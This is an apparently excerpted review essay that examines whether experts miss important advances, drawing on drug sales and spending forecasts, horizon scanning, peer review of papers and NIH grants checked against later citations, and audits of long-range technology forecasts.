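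Recent evaluations of devices and diagnostic tests leave out misses. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) followed 338 non-drug technologies that a Spanish program had identified from 2016 to 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the program's main sources, 31 percent of the technologies later had a full assessment, and the program had identified all of them three years earlier. If a full assessment indicates importance, 31 percent is a rough positive predictive value.

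*PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the technologies assessed by Singapore's system with ten trends picked by a Canadian agency. This comparison measures whether two forecasters agree, but both could have overlooked the same technology. Comparing systems is also difficult because the field has no standard for reporting how staff identify, select and prioritize technologies, according to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*.

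### Forecasts of sales and spending

Analysts, companies and health services also forecast how much a drug will sell or cost, so their records can show underestimates as well as misses. In 2013 Cha, Rifai and Sarraf, of the consulting firm McKinsey, compared about 1,700 analyst forecasts for 260 drugs with the drugs' peak sales. Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts study finds they're mostly wrong* reports that forecasts made a year before launch were off by 71 percent, and that forecasts made six years after launch were still off by 45 percent.

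The forecasts were often far off, but they showed little overall bias toward being too high or too low. More than 60 percent of them missed by over 40 percent in one direction or the other, yet the median was within 4 percent of actual sales, according to extracts in *[LINK] Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*. One participant in that online discussion objects that the forecasters were Wall Street analysts, who are not known for accuracy or lack of bias, and asks for companies' internal projections instead. That is a reasonable objection to using the result to measure how well the best-informed people could forecast.

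Forecasts that companies submit to health insurers are closer to what the participant wanted, although a company may have reasons to bias them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for 102 drugs that Austria's social insurers agreed to reimburse. The median forecast for the first three years was 33 percent too high. Companies forecast more than double the actual sales for 37.3 percent of the drugs, and less than half for 18.6 percent. The paper also cites two other sets of forecasts. In Wales, companies overestimated spending in 82 percent of their submissions for 49 medicines. In the United States, 25 forecasts for 16 new drugs, made by consultants, analysts and a non-profit organization, averaged 5.5 times actual sales.

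*A retrospective analysis of budget impact models* compares 12 company models with actual drug use in Ireland. Five overestimated use in every year studied, and another five underestimated it in every year. Of 113 drug assessments, the researchers excluded 37 because the drug had several uses and they couldn't separate the spending, and five more because the drug treated hepatitis C. Drugs often reach very large sales by gaining new uses, so the sample provides little evidence about the biggest successes.

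In Bulgaria, by contrast, forecasts tended to be too low, although a check after one year would have suggested they were too high. Kostadinov, Raycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Budget Impact Projections in Bulgarian Health Technology Assessment*, followed 12 medicines that received a positive decision in 2019. In 2020, total spending was less than half of what the forecasts implied. By 2025, the median medicine had 1.6 times as many patients as forecast. The cancer drug Bavencio had about 170 patients in a typical month, 21 times the forecast of 8, while another cancer drug, Cotellic, had about one patient against a forecast of 45.

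Adding many forecasts together hides much of this error. *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure* (Linnér, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) evaluated ten years of spending forecasts for the Stockholm region. Forecasts made early in the year missed that year's growth in total drug spending by 1.9 percentage points on average. The forecasts were far less accurate for individual groups of drugs, 106 of which had records complete enough to analyze. Forecasts made early in the year accounted for 58 percent of the variation in how much spending on each group changed, while forecasts made a year earlier accounted for only 5 percent. Their accuracy didn't improve over the decade.

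### Were the errors larger for the biggest drugs?

*Pharma, don't abandon the blockbuster drug model just yet* (Hattem, Rovner and colleagues, 2024) compared sales forecasts from December 2016 with results for drugs launched from 2017 to 2019. Most drugs whose sales peaked below $250 million fell short of their forecasts. Most blockbusters, which the article defines as drugs with more than $1 billion in sales potential, beat theirs, and the biggest sellers did so by the widest margins. The HIV drug Biktarvy, for example, sold about four times its forecast in 2021. Because these errors partly canceled out, the total forecast for all the drugs launched was within about 20 percent of actual sales.

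A large majority of drugs can therefore fall short of their forecasts even when the forecast for the whole market is fairly accurate. McKinsey's *The secret of successful drug launches* (2014) reports that two-thirds of 210 new drugs missed their sales forecasts in the first year. L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* finds that about half of all launches over 15 years fell more than 20 percent short of expectations. Analysts look too optimistic when judged by the typical drug but too pessimistic when judged by the most successful ones.

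Hattem and colleagues call the pattern a systematic bias toward a presumed average. But grouping drugs by how much they eventually sold will produce this pattern even when the forecasts are sound, for the reasons given in the section on theory. Analysts had also risk-adjusted the forecasts, reducing them to allow for the chance that a drug would never be approved. If a drug has a 60 percent chance of approval and would then sell $1 billion, its risk-adjusted forecast is $600 million. If it is approved and sells as expected, it will beat that forecast by two-thirds. Hattem and colleagues say that the biggest sellers exceeded their forecasts by more than this adjustment could explain. That's plausible for a drug that sold four times its forecast, but it doesn't remove the problem of grouping drugs by their eventual sales.

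A better test is whether drugs with larger forecasts later had proportionally larger spending. In Bulgaria, a 1 percent larger forecast went with about 1 percent more spending. If forecasters had been too timid about drugs they expected to be large, spending would have risen by more than 1 percent. However, the estimate rests on about a dozen drugs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Kostadinov and colleagues also used each drug's actual price to calculate both its forecast cost and its real cost, so some of the agreement comes from the shared price.

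The other evidence on which drugs forecasters underrate is mixed. Analysts tended to underestimate cancer drugs and overestimate heart and nervous-system drugs, according to Fierce Pharma, perhaps because cancer drugs gain new uses over time. In Austria, companies overestimated the more innovative drugs by a median of 84 percent and the less innovative ones by a median of 4 percent. The Austrian result suggests that people don't generally underrate new kinds of drug, though companies may be more hopeful than outsiders about their most novel products.

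Stockholm's forecasts were off by more than 25 million Swedish kronor (about €2.3 million) for 12 groups of drugs. Seven of these errors were overestimates and five were underestimates. The largest was an underestimate of spending on antiviral drugs in 2014, which exceeded the forecast by 164 million kronor because doctors took up the new hepatitis C drugs very quickly. That error was more than twice the next largest. Dutch officials overestimated spending on the new hepatitis C drugs, predicting €388 million to €510 million when the actual figure was €248 million. In both places everyone knew the drugs were coming and would matter, so neither error counts as missing an important drug.

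Forecasters do miss some important drugs, though these tend to be smaller. A third of the drugs launched from 2017 to 2019 had no consensus forecast in December 2016, and Hattem and colleagues found that on average they earned half as much in their first four years as the drugs that had one. Whether a drug had a forecast was therefore some indication of how well it would sell. This is hard to reconcile with a Boston Consulting Group study, described in the Timmerman Report, which found essentially no correlation between the peak sales predicted at approval and actual peak sales. Analysts may be able to tell which drugs deserve a forecast but not which of those drugs will sell best.

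Early sales data seem to improve forecasts more than expertise does. *A novel method for predicting the budget impact of innovative medicines* presents a statistical model for predicting Dutch spending on cancer drugs, built on 25 drugs and tested on 44. Each error is the factor by which a prediction was too high or too low, so a prediction of half or double the actual spending has an error of 2. The median error was 1.57, but a minority of predictions were so far off that the mean was 2.94. The errors were largest when the model had no sales data for the drug.

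### Predicting whether a treatment works

A drug can sell well without working much better than the alternatives, so predicting sales is different from predicting medical value. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists for the probability that each of five ongoing trials in their own specialty would meet its main goal. They graded the answers using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better.

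The oncologists averaged 0.29. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and a simple algorithm based on past success rates scored 0.19. The oncologists weren't especially pessimistic, since their average forecast was 34 percent and 40 percent of the trials succeeded, but they could barely tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful trial, an individual oncologist would have rated the successful one higher about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

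Pooling the forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but did not improve the ranking of the trials. The successful trial received the higher pooled forecast in only 43 percent of pairs. If each oncologist had a little real information and made independent errors, averaging should have improved the ranking, as it did in the noisy-score model. The Brier score probably improved because averaging made extreme forecasts more moderate. However, with five trials in each of three specialties, the sample is too small to rule out moderate skill. Tr
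ials are also a hard test of forecasting skill, because doctors usually run them when the existing evidence leaves the answer open.

The Danish oncologists did much better at predicting which drugs would affect health care. This may have been an easier question, since a specialist can have a good sense of what colleagues will prescribe without knowing whether it works. They were also predicting their own profession's behavior, and may have helped make their predictions come true.

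### When a warning changes the outcome

Simpson and colleagues warn that an early-warning system can look less accurate than it is if its warnings lead to action that reduces the predicted impact. Suppose that five of the 31 false alarms in the reconstructed British table were technologies that would have had a high impact if officials hadn't acted on the warning. The system would then have identified ten of 12 important technologies instead of five of seven. Its sensitivity would rise from 71 to 83 percent, and its positive predictive value would double from 14 to 28 percent.

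Warnings can also increase a drug's impact. In England, a flag can lead to an appraisal by NICE, and when NICE recommends a treatment, the health service normally has three months to make it available. Without the flag, the drug might have reached patients later or not at all. In that case, the flag helped make the forecast correct, and the system looks more accurate than it was. A researcher can't tell which of these effects is larger without knowing what officials did after each flag.

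Forecasts of spending have the same problem. Kossmeier and colleagues point out that a high forecast can lead officials to restrict a drug, as many did with the new hepatitis C treatments. If Dutch officials restricted the drugs because they expected to spend up to €510 million, the forecast was wrong partly because they acted on it. Evaluators could reduce the problem by recording every restriction or recommendation that followed a flag and comparing flagged drugs with similar drugs that nobody acted on.

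### Spending and health benefit

Most of these studies measure importance by sales or spending, which is useful to an official balancing a budget but a poor guide to which drugs do the most good. Of the 101 Austrian drugs rated for therapeutic benefit, only nine offered a major benefit over existing treatments, though insurers had agreed to pay for all 101. The sales forecasts' accuracy had no clear relation to that rating, but nine drugs are too few to show whether forecasters recognize the treatments that matter most to patients.

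Simpson and colleagues checked forecasts against expert opinion three to five years later, which can take account of more than money but depends on the experts' judgment. Sales figures are more objective but less complete. The Swedish record excludes vaccines because complete sales data weren't available. Its second-year cutoff also works against drugs that sell slowly at first, such as the newer blood thinners, which companies first marketed for narrow uses. And if the Swedish system had flagged a cheap drug that saved many lives but sold less than €4 million a year, that flag would count as a false alarm.

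## Peer review decisions checked against later citations

Peer review is a good test of whether experts miss important advances, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If that journal publishes it, researchers can compare its citation count with those of the accepted papers, which they can't do for an unfunded grant proposal. Reviewers also give scores, so researchers can check whether they can order the best papers as well as keep out the worst.

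### Two committees at NeurIPS

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees judge them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), the two program chairs, later reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

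The committees were no less consistent in choosing papers than in rejecting them, after allowing for acceptances being much rarer. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, and rejected about 82 percent of the papers that the other rejected. Committees choosing at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 26 percent of acceptances and 74 percent of rejections. In both cases, the real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

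Two committees can agree and still be wrong, for example if both favor papers with long reference lists. Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked up the papers' citation counts about seven years later. They found counts for all 414 accepted papers and for 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. Because a few papers receive a very large share of citations, they used the logarithm of the count (plus one, to allow for papers with none). A correlation of 1 between reviewers' ratings and log citations would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

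| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with log citations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 0.038 |
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers." This overstates how well reviewers identified poor papers. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in log citations. If scores and log citations both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two rejected papers would collect more citations about 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for two accepted papers. The reviewers were weak at ordering papers in both groups, and the question is whether they were really weaker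 with accepted papers.

### Range restriction

The accepted NeurIPS papers have a narrow range of review scores, because a paper generally needed a high score to get in. A correlation shrinks when only a narrow range of values is kept, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but almost not at all among people between 180 and 182 centimeters tall.

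A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the conference accepts exactly the top quarter, and that a higher score goes with more citations to the same degree all along the scale. Let *ρ* be the correlation over all submissions, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of scores within a group divided by the spread over all submissions. The correlation within the group is then

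*ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²).

For the top quarter, *u* is about 0.49, and for the other three-quarters it is about 0.73. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies a correlation of 0.29 over all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. So even if reviewers were equally good at every level, the correlation would still have been lower among accepted papers than among rejected ones.

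The measured correlation among accepted papers was even lower, at 0.05. Given the standard errors, a difference this large from 0.15 would occur by chance about one time in 13. By this calculation, range restriction explains about 40 percent of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05. The rest is weak evidence that the reviewers were worse at ordering the best papers. The conference didn't follow the scores exactly, so the restriction was probably milder than the calculation assumes and explains somewhat less of the gap.

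Pooling accepted and rejected papers would avoid the restriction, and the pooled correlation looks strong, but part of it may be an effect of acceptance. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, accepted papers came out earlier, and appearing at a prominent conference probably brought them extra citations.

The 0.22 correlation for rejected papers has a similar problem. Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 appeared at other conferences or in journals, 177 only on a preprint server, and 76 as files with no venue. If higher-scoring papers got into better-known venues and drew more citations for that reason, some of the correlation reflects the venue rather than the reviewers' foresight. The accepted papers all had the same venue, so differences in venue could not have raised their correlation.

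The 584 untraced papers probably have the opposite effect. If most were weak papers that their authors abandoned, including them would strengthen the link between low scores and low impact. But the search relied on similar titles and the same contact author, so it could have missed a successful paper whose title had changed.

### What the reviewers were asked

Under the reviewing instructions, the quality score covered technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance. It was not meant to forecast citations, and a sound paper can be about something few people work on. Reviewers also answered a separate two-option question about whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on part of the field. Among accepted papers, these answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations and predicted them better than the ten-point quality score did.

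Reviewers also rated their confidence in their own reviews, and this rating was the best predictor of citations. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that a clearly written paper both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. The review forms therefore held some information about which accepted papers would matter that the quality score left out, so reviewers' apparent inability to spot good papers was partly due to the question they were asked. But the impact question accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in log citations, and the two committees' answers to it correlated at only 0.27.

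The reviewers missed at least one very important paper, since the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The conference had still accepted two of the three most-cited papers in the traced group, whereas random selection from that group would have caught about one. Three papers are too few to show whether the reviewers could identify the most-cited work.

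### The 14 papers that three medical journals rejected

The three journals in Kyle Siler's study, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*, look much worse because they rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers. The papers dated from 2003 and 2004. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), 808 papers were eventually published. The three journals accepted 62 of these. If they had chosen those 62 at random, the probability of rejecting all 14 would have been 746/808 × 745/807 × … × 733/795, or 0.32, the one-in-three chance mentioned earlier.

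The result does make it unlikely that the journals were very good at recognizing such papers. If they had been three times as likely to accept a top-14 paper as an average one, they would have had only about a 3 percent chance of rejecting all 14. If they had been twice as likely, the chance would have been about 10 percent, which is too high to rule out modest skill.

A cutoff of 14 also makes the record look worse than other cutoffs would. *What does peer review know?*, Clancy's review of research on this question, points out that the journals accepted the fifteenth most-cited paper. They therefore accepted one of the top 15, while random selection would have accepted 1.2 on average.

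Editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them for review, so reviewers had little to do with most of these misses. Editors did the same to 722 of the 1,008 submissions, or about 10 in every 14. Such screening is common at prominent journals. Editors at *Science* reject about 80 percent of submissions before review, according to the University of Vermont.

Some of the rejections may not have been mistakes by the journals' own standards. Bloom (2014), then executive editor of the *British Medical Journal*, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that its research editors look for potential impact on clinical practice and breadth of interest, not future citations. A paper on a laboratory method could be heavily cited and still be a poor fit for practicing doctors. This is a fair defense of individual rejections, and it also means the study is a poor test of how well editors can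 predict citations, since they weren't trying to.

Clancy reports that among 89 papers that the journals rejected after review, those with better review scores tended to receive more citations, though the correlation was weak. The correlation among 40 accepted papers was also positive but could have been due to chance. With only 40 papers, a true correlation of 0.2 would usually go undetected.

These misses mostly caused delay. Other journals took all of the highly cited papers within 500 days, so the authors lost time and the first journals lost the credit, but readers still got the research.

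### Grant reviewers and the most successful projects

Clancy's largest source of evidence is a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Expert reviewers had given each proposal a percentile score, with 0 the best. Li and Agha compared these scores with the papers, patents and citations that each grant later produced. All the proposals were funded, so differences in outcomes couldn't simply be the effect of getting the money.

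Famous scientists might get good scores and many citations even if reviewers learn nothing from their proposals. Li and Agha therefore compared grants from the same year and review committee, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. A score about ten points worse was still associated with 15 percent fewer citations, as well as 16 percent fewer papers in the top 5 percent by citations, 19 percent fewer in the top 1 percent and 22 percent fewer in the top 0.1 percent. The association was therefore stronger for the most highly cited papers, where people suspect expert reviewers' scores are less informative.

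The relationship was also steepest among the best-scoring grants. A grant with a score near 0 produced roughly twice as many top-0.1-percent papers as one with a score of 10. Clancy doesn't find this very impressive, and suggests that highly accurate reviewers might have produced about a tenfold difference.

At the other end, Li and Agha found no evidence that the scores helped screen out projects that led to little-cited papers, after controlling for the applicants' records. Range restriction affects this result too, because reviewers had already rejected most weak proposals, and only about 1 percent of the funded grants had scores worse than 50. A sample of funded grants can't show how well reviewers recognize a hopeless proposal, so this result doesn't establish that they are better at spotting successes than at dismissing failures.

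### Two readings of the same grants

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same grants and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. When one grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54 percent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

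The two teams agree about the data more than their conclusions suggest. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in score went with about 9.6 more citations. A ten-point improvement would therefore go with about 96 more, a large difference given that half of the grants had fewer than 128. But grants with the same score typically differed by far more, with a standard deviation of about 600 citations. Scores can therefore help predict the average citations of a thousand grants, but they help very little in predicting which of two grants will do better.

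The difference between the two teams' results looks larger because they handled citations differently. Fang and colleagues used raw counts, so a few very highly cited grants account for much of the variation that the scores failed to explain. Li and Agha measured percentage differences. Clancy guesses that this choice explains the disagreement and prefers the percentage approach for such lopsided data. That seems right for judging whether reviewers have any skill. But a funder who cares about total impact still needs the raw counts, and the scores' poor fit to those counts limits their use.

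Fang and colleagues also narrowed the range of scores, which weakens a correlation, as explained above. They did so because a funder who can afford only the top tenth of proposals needs to know whether reviewers can choose within that group. They didn't adjust for the year of each grant, but they cite Li and Agha's finding that adjusting for it made little difference.

Based on these results, Fang and colleagues suggest choosing the best 20 percent of proposals and then funding some of them by lottery. But in their data, grants with scores of 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest, and a lottery over the whole 20 percent would ignore that difference. A lottery among scores from 3 to 20 would lose much less information.

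### Rejected proposals that got money anyway

A US stimulus law in 2009 gave the NIH $1.7 billion for research projects that it would not normally have funded. This came close to a test that forecasters usually lack, in which dismissed candidates get a chance to succeed. Clancy describes a 2015 study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared these projects with normally funded ones. A normally funded project had a 7 percent chance of producing a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, compared with 4 percent for a stimulus-funded project.

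The reviewers had therefore picked better projects on average, but they had also turned down many that could have succeeded. In groups of equal size, about four stimulus-funded projects would have produced a top paper for every seven that the reviewers had favored. By this measure, the reviewers were right about 7 percent of the projects they favored and 96 percent of those they turned down, mostly because top papers are rare. The NIH didn't choose the stimulus projects at random. If it chose the best of those it had been unable to afford, rejected proposals in general would have done worse.

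### Evidence from whole fields

Economists often post drafts before a journal accepts them, which makes rejected papers easy to follow. Card and DellaVigna used this in 2020 to study about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. As Clancy reports, papers with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to end up among the top 2 percent by citations. Among the papers these journals rejected, those with better reviews also tended to receive more citations, so publication in a famous journal can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers in economics therefore have some ability to recognize the most influential papers, though this doesn't tell us how many they miss.

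Ecology journals also seem to recognize many important papers. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors about the submission history of their published papers and got usable answers for 10,580. They called a paper high-impact if it drew more citations than 90 percent of the papers in the journal it was submitted to. Editors at the average journal were 23 percent as likely to reject a high-impact paper without review as an ordinary one, and 41 percent as likely to reject it after review.

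These figures probably overstate the journals' skill. Authors sent 78 percent of rejected papers to less prominent journals, where papers tend to attract fewer citations. Rejection could therefore keep a good paper below the 90 percent bar, and the journal's mistake would not be counted. The survey also left out papers that were never published, and authors seem to have underreported rejections. Paine and Fox both held editorial posts at one of the journals they studied.

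Paine and Fox also describe mistaken rejections as infrequent. They found that 9.2 percent of rejected papers went on to be in the top tenth of the journal that finally published them. That is close to the 10 percent expected for papers in general, so rejected papers were nearly as likely as others to stand out in their new and usually less prominent journals. Only 3.8 percent of the papers that moved to a less prominent journal drew more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. This is better evidence of skill in peer review, although the change of journal could also have lowered the number.

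A review process can also do well on average but less well at selecting the most cited papers. *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, used to let members of the US National Academy of Sciences publish through a separate route with less conventional review. Rand and Pfeiffer compared citations for more than 2,600 papers from 2004 and 2005. *The Scientist* reports that papers that went through standard review had more citations on average, but the most cited tenth of papers from the members' route had more than the most cited tenth of the others. Standard review may have kept out some exceptional papers along with weak ones. However, academy members are unusually accomplished, so their best papers might have drawn more citations under any system.

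### Harsh reviews and imperfect measures

A reviewer can criticize a paper without dismissing it. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze the correspondence between reviewers and authors for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. Papers that drew stronger criticism and needed more revision tended to have more citations three years after publication. The relationship held after adjusting for the size and experience of the author team, the number of reviewers and the year.

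Reviewers may have put more effort into papers that make important claims, or the revisions may have improved the papers. The pattern could also come from the sample, which contains only accepted papers. A harshly criticized paper that was accepted probably had some strength that persuaded the editors, whereas a mildly criticized paper could be accepted with less. Harsh criticism might therefore correlate with high impact among accepted papers even if it correlated with low impact among all submissions. The result is a reason not to treat a list of objections as a prediction that a paper will fail, but it doesn't show that reviewers can identify future successes.

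Citations are also a noisy measure of importance. They miss uses in industry and public policy, and a widely used method can be cited more than a deeper discovery. This noise weakens the correlation between citations and reviewers' scores, so it can help explain why reviewers look poor at predicting impact in general. It explains a difference in their accuracy between the top and bottom papers only if citations measure importance less well among good papers than among bad ones.

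Reviewers may also be judging something other than how often a paper will be cited. Clancy describes a study of 167 papers published in the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s, which found no significant relationship between review scores and citations. Few of the reviewers' comments were about the choice of topic, and most concerned the soundness of the argument, specific criticisms or general impressions. But with only 167 papers, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The range-restriction calculation predicted roughly that correlation for NeurIPS if reviewers there had been equally good at every level, so a study of this size could easily miss it.

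## Technology forecasts checked years later

Most researchers who check technology forecasts start from an old list of predictions and see which came true, because there is no record of the inventions that forecasters never thought of. This method can find false alarms and wrong dates, but not important technologies that nobody listed.

The reverse design is to start from technologies that became important and check whether earlier forecasts included them. The Swedish drug study did something similar, starting from an outside list of new medicines. No such list exists for technology in general, and few researchers have tried the reverse design. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) call the lack of any count of misses a "profound limitation" of their own study and say it is common in the field.

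Forecasters could reduce the problem by writing down what they dismiss. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care that predicted nine developments would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, but the total doesn't show whether the five errors were misses or false alarms.

### Checking the predictions that were made

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, audited the timing of forecasts. They counted a forecast as correct if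 the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

| Audit | Technology forecasts | Years ahead | Rule for a correct forecast | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Average grade of "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye et al. | 300 | 1 to 10; 11 or more | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39%; 14% |
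| Mullins | 128 | 10 or more | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Working system somewhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

The military forecasts look best partly because their scoring rule was lenient. Kott and Perconti's ten assessors gave full credit if, by 2020, a system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use in any technologically developed country. The system didn't have to be important, and it could have arrived decades early. A 1995 forecast that a weapon would exist by 2020 would be correct under this rule if the weapon appeared in 2005, but wrong under the 30 percent rule. The assessors could therefore record almost no errors other than promising too much.

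The choice of documents matters too. Using the same rule, Fye et al. found that 14 percent of long-term forecasts were right, while Mullins found 37 percent. Among Mullins's 16 documents, a NASA study of space technology was right about 68 percent of the time, while a 1964 study by the research organization RAND, based mostly on expert opinion, was right less than 20 percent of the time. Mullins estimates that random guessing would have been right 21 percent of the time.

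Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities of 17 to 83 percent. They must have thought each innovation on the main list more than 83 percent likely, yet only about 45 percent came true. The futurist Andy Hines later regraded the main list and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Counting every close call as correct would raise the total to 74 percent, still below 83 percent.

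Errors in technology forecasts varied by field. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that extrapolating the trends of 1966 would have overestimated progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and underestimated it only in electronics. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) reports that forecasts of US manufacturing technology since 1950 also erred in both directions.

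The evidence on dates looks more balanced, since Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But researchers can calculate an error in years only for events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, which covered population, economics and other subjects as well as technology, only 236 had an arrival date. Most of the other 187 presumably predicted events that had not happened, which is the most extreme way for a forecast to be too early. Leaving them out makes forecasters look less overoptimistic than they were.

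Mullins analyzed 58 of the RAND experts' forecasts. Nineteen had come true, on average about six years earlier than predicted, and the other 39 had no arrival date. So the experts were too cautious about the things that happened and too hopeful about many that didn't. Some forecasts may only appear to have come true early, because the RAND study also predicted a few things that seem to have existed already, such as vaccines against both viruses and bacteria.

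Forecasters can also foresee a change but pick the wrong technology. In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (2026), Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues checked transport predictions from Japanese Delphi surveys, which poll experts repeatedly and anonymously. The experts often erred in medium-term predictions, and one of the researchers suggests that they struggled to tell which of several similar technologies would succeed commercially. For example, it was hard to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen cars. Someone who flagged hydrogen and dismissed batteries would have had both a false alarm and a miss, despite correctly expecting a shift away from gasoline.

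Forecasts about computing and communications did unusually well. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in these areas were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. In the military audit, forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87 out of 1, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright attributes the success to the steady rise in computing's capabilities and fall in its costs, which were already visible in 1967.

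### Looking for what the lists left out

The research firm Gartner publishes a yearly chart called the Hype Cycle, which places emerging technologies on a curve from early excitement through disappointment to routine use. Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed 20 years of these charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to Icon Ventures, the predictions held up "not that well."

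Mullany found errors of both kinds. One of the lessons, as summarized in *Worth Reading* (2020), is that nobody noticed major technologies even when they were becoming mainstream. Another is that many technologies die. Others never seem to get closer, according to an extract in Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017). In 2000 the chart put quantum computing more than a decade away, and Mullany thought in 2016 that it probably still was.

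In effect, Mullany counted a miss when a major technology went mainstream without first appearing on the charts. That is the right kind of error to look for, but the count relies on one investor's view of which technologies were major. Calculating sensitivity would also require the number of major technologies that did appear on the charts.

A review of a US Army forecast comes closer to the reverse design. The National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992) forecast which technologies were likely to be available to the Army within 10 to 15 years. The Army's chief scientist later asked how accurate the forecast had been. To find out, Lyons, Chait and Willcox interviewed senior Army scientists for *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report* (2008). The scientists identified which predictions were about right, which had underestimated or overestimated progress,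 which were wrong, and which developments the forecast had missed.

The most serious misses were the World Wide Web and the spread of personal computers connected to it. Others included wireless technology, handheld GPS receivers, small drones, and robots for handling bombs. A miss here means a development that an interviewed scientist thought of but did not find in the relevant part of *STAR 21*. Some of these developments did appear in other parts of the forecast, so the list includes some that the forecast as a whole did not miss. It may also omit some misses, since it depends on what the scientists happened to remember.

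A similar forecast by the US Air Force did anticipate the internet, wireless networks and handheld GPS. But the Air Force finished its study in 1995, when the public was already using web browsers, whereas the Army began its study in 1988. The comparison is therefore better evidence that forecasting later helps than that the Air Force panel had better judgment.

The Army review also changes the picture of computing, which was one of the easiest fields to forecast when judged by the predictions people made, but one of the hardest when judged by what they left out. Both can be true of a fast-moving field, because most of what forecasters promise will arrive, along with important things they didn't think of. An audit that uses only the forward design would therefore give a forecaster of computing too much credit.

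### Why expert panels overlook advances

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) attributes much of this to who takes part. People often join a panel because they already share a view, which makes them less willing to consider what outsiders think. They may dismiss a technology because it looked unpromising or had few users at first. Organizers tend to invite established experts, although younger researchers and entrepreneurs create many new technologies. Panel members may also assume that future users will share their own tastes, such as a preference for paper books.

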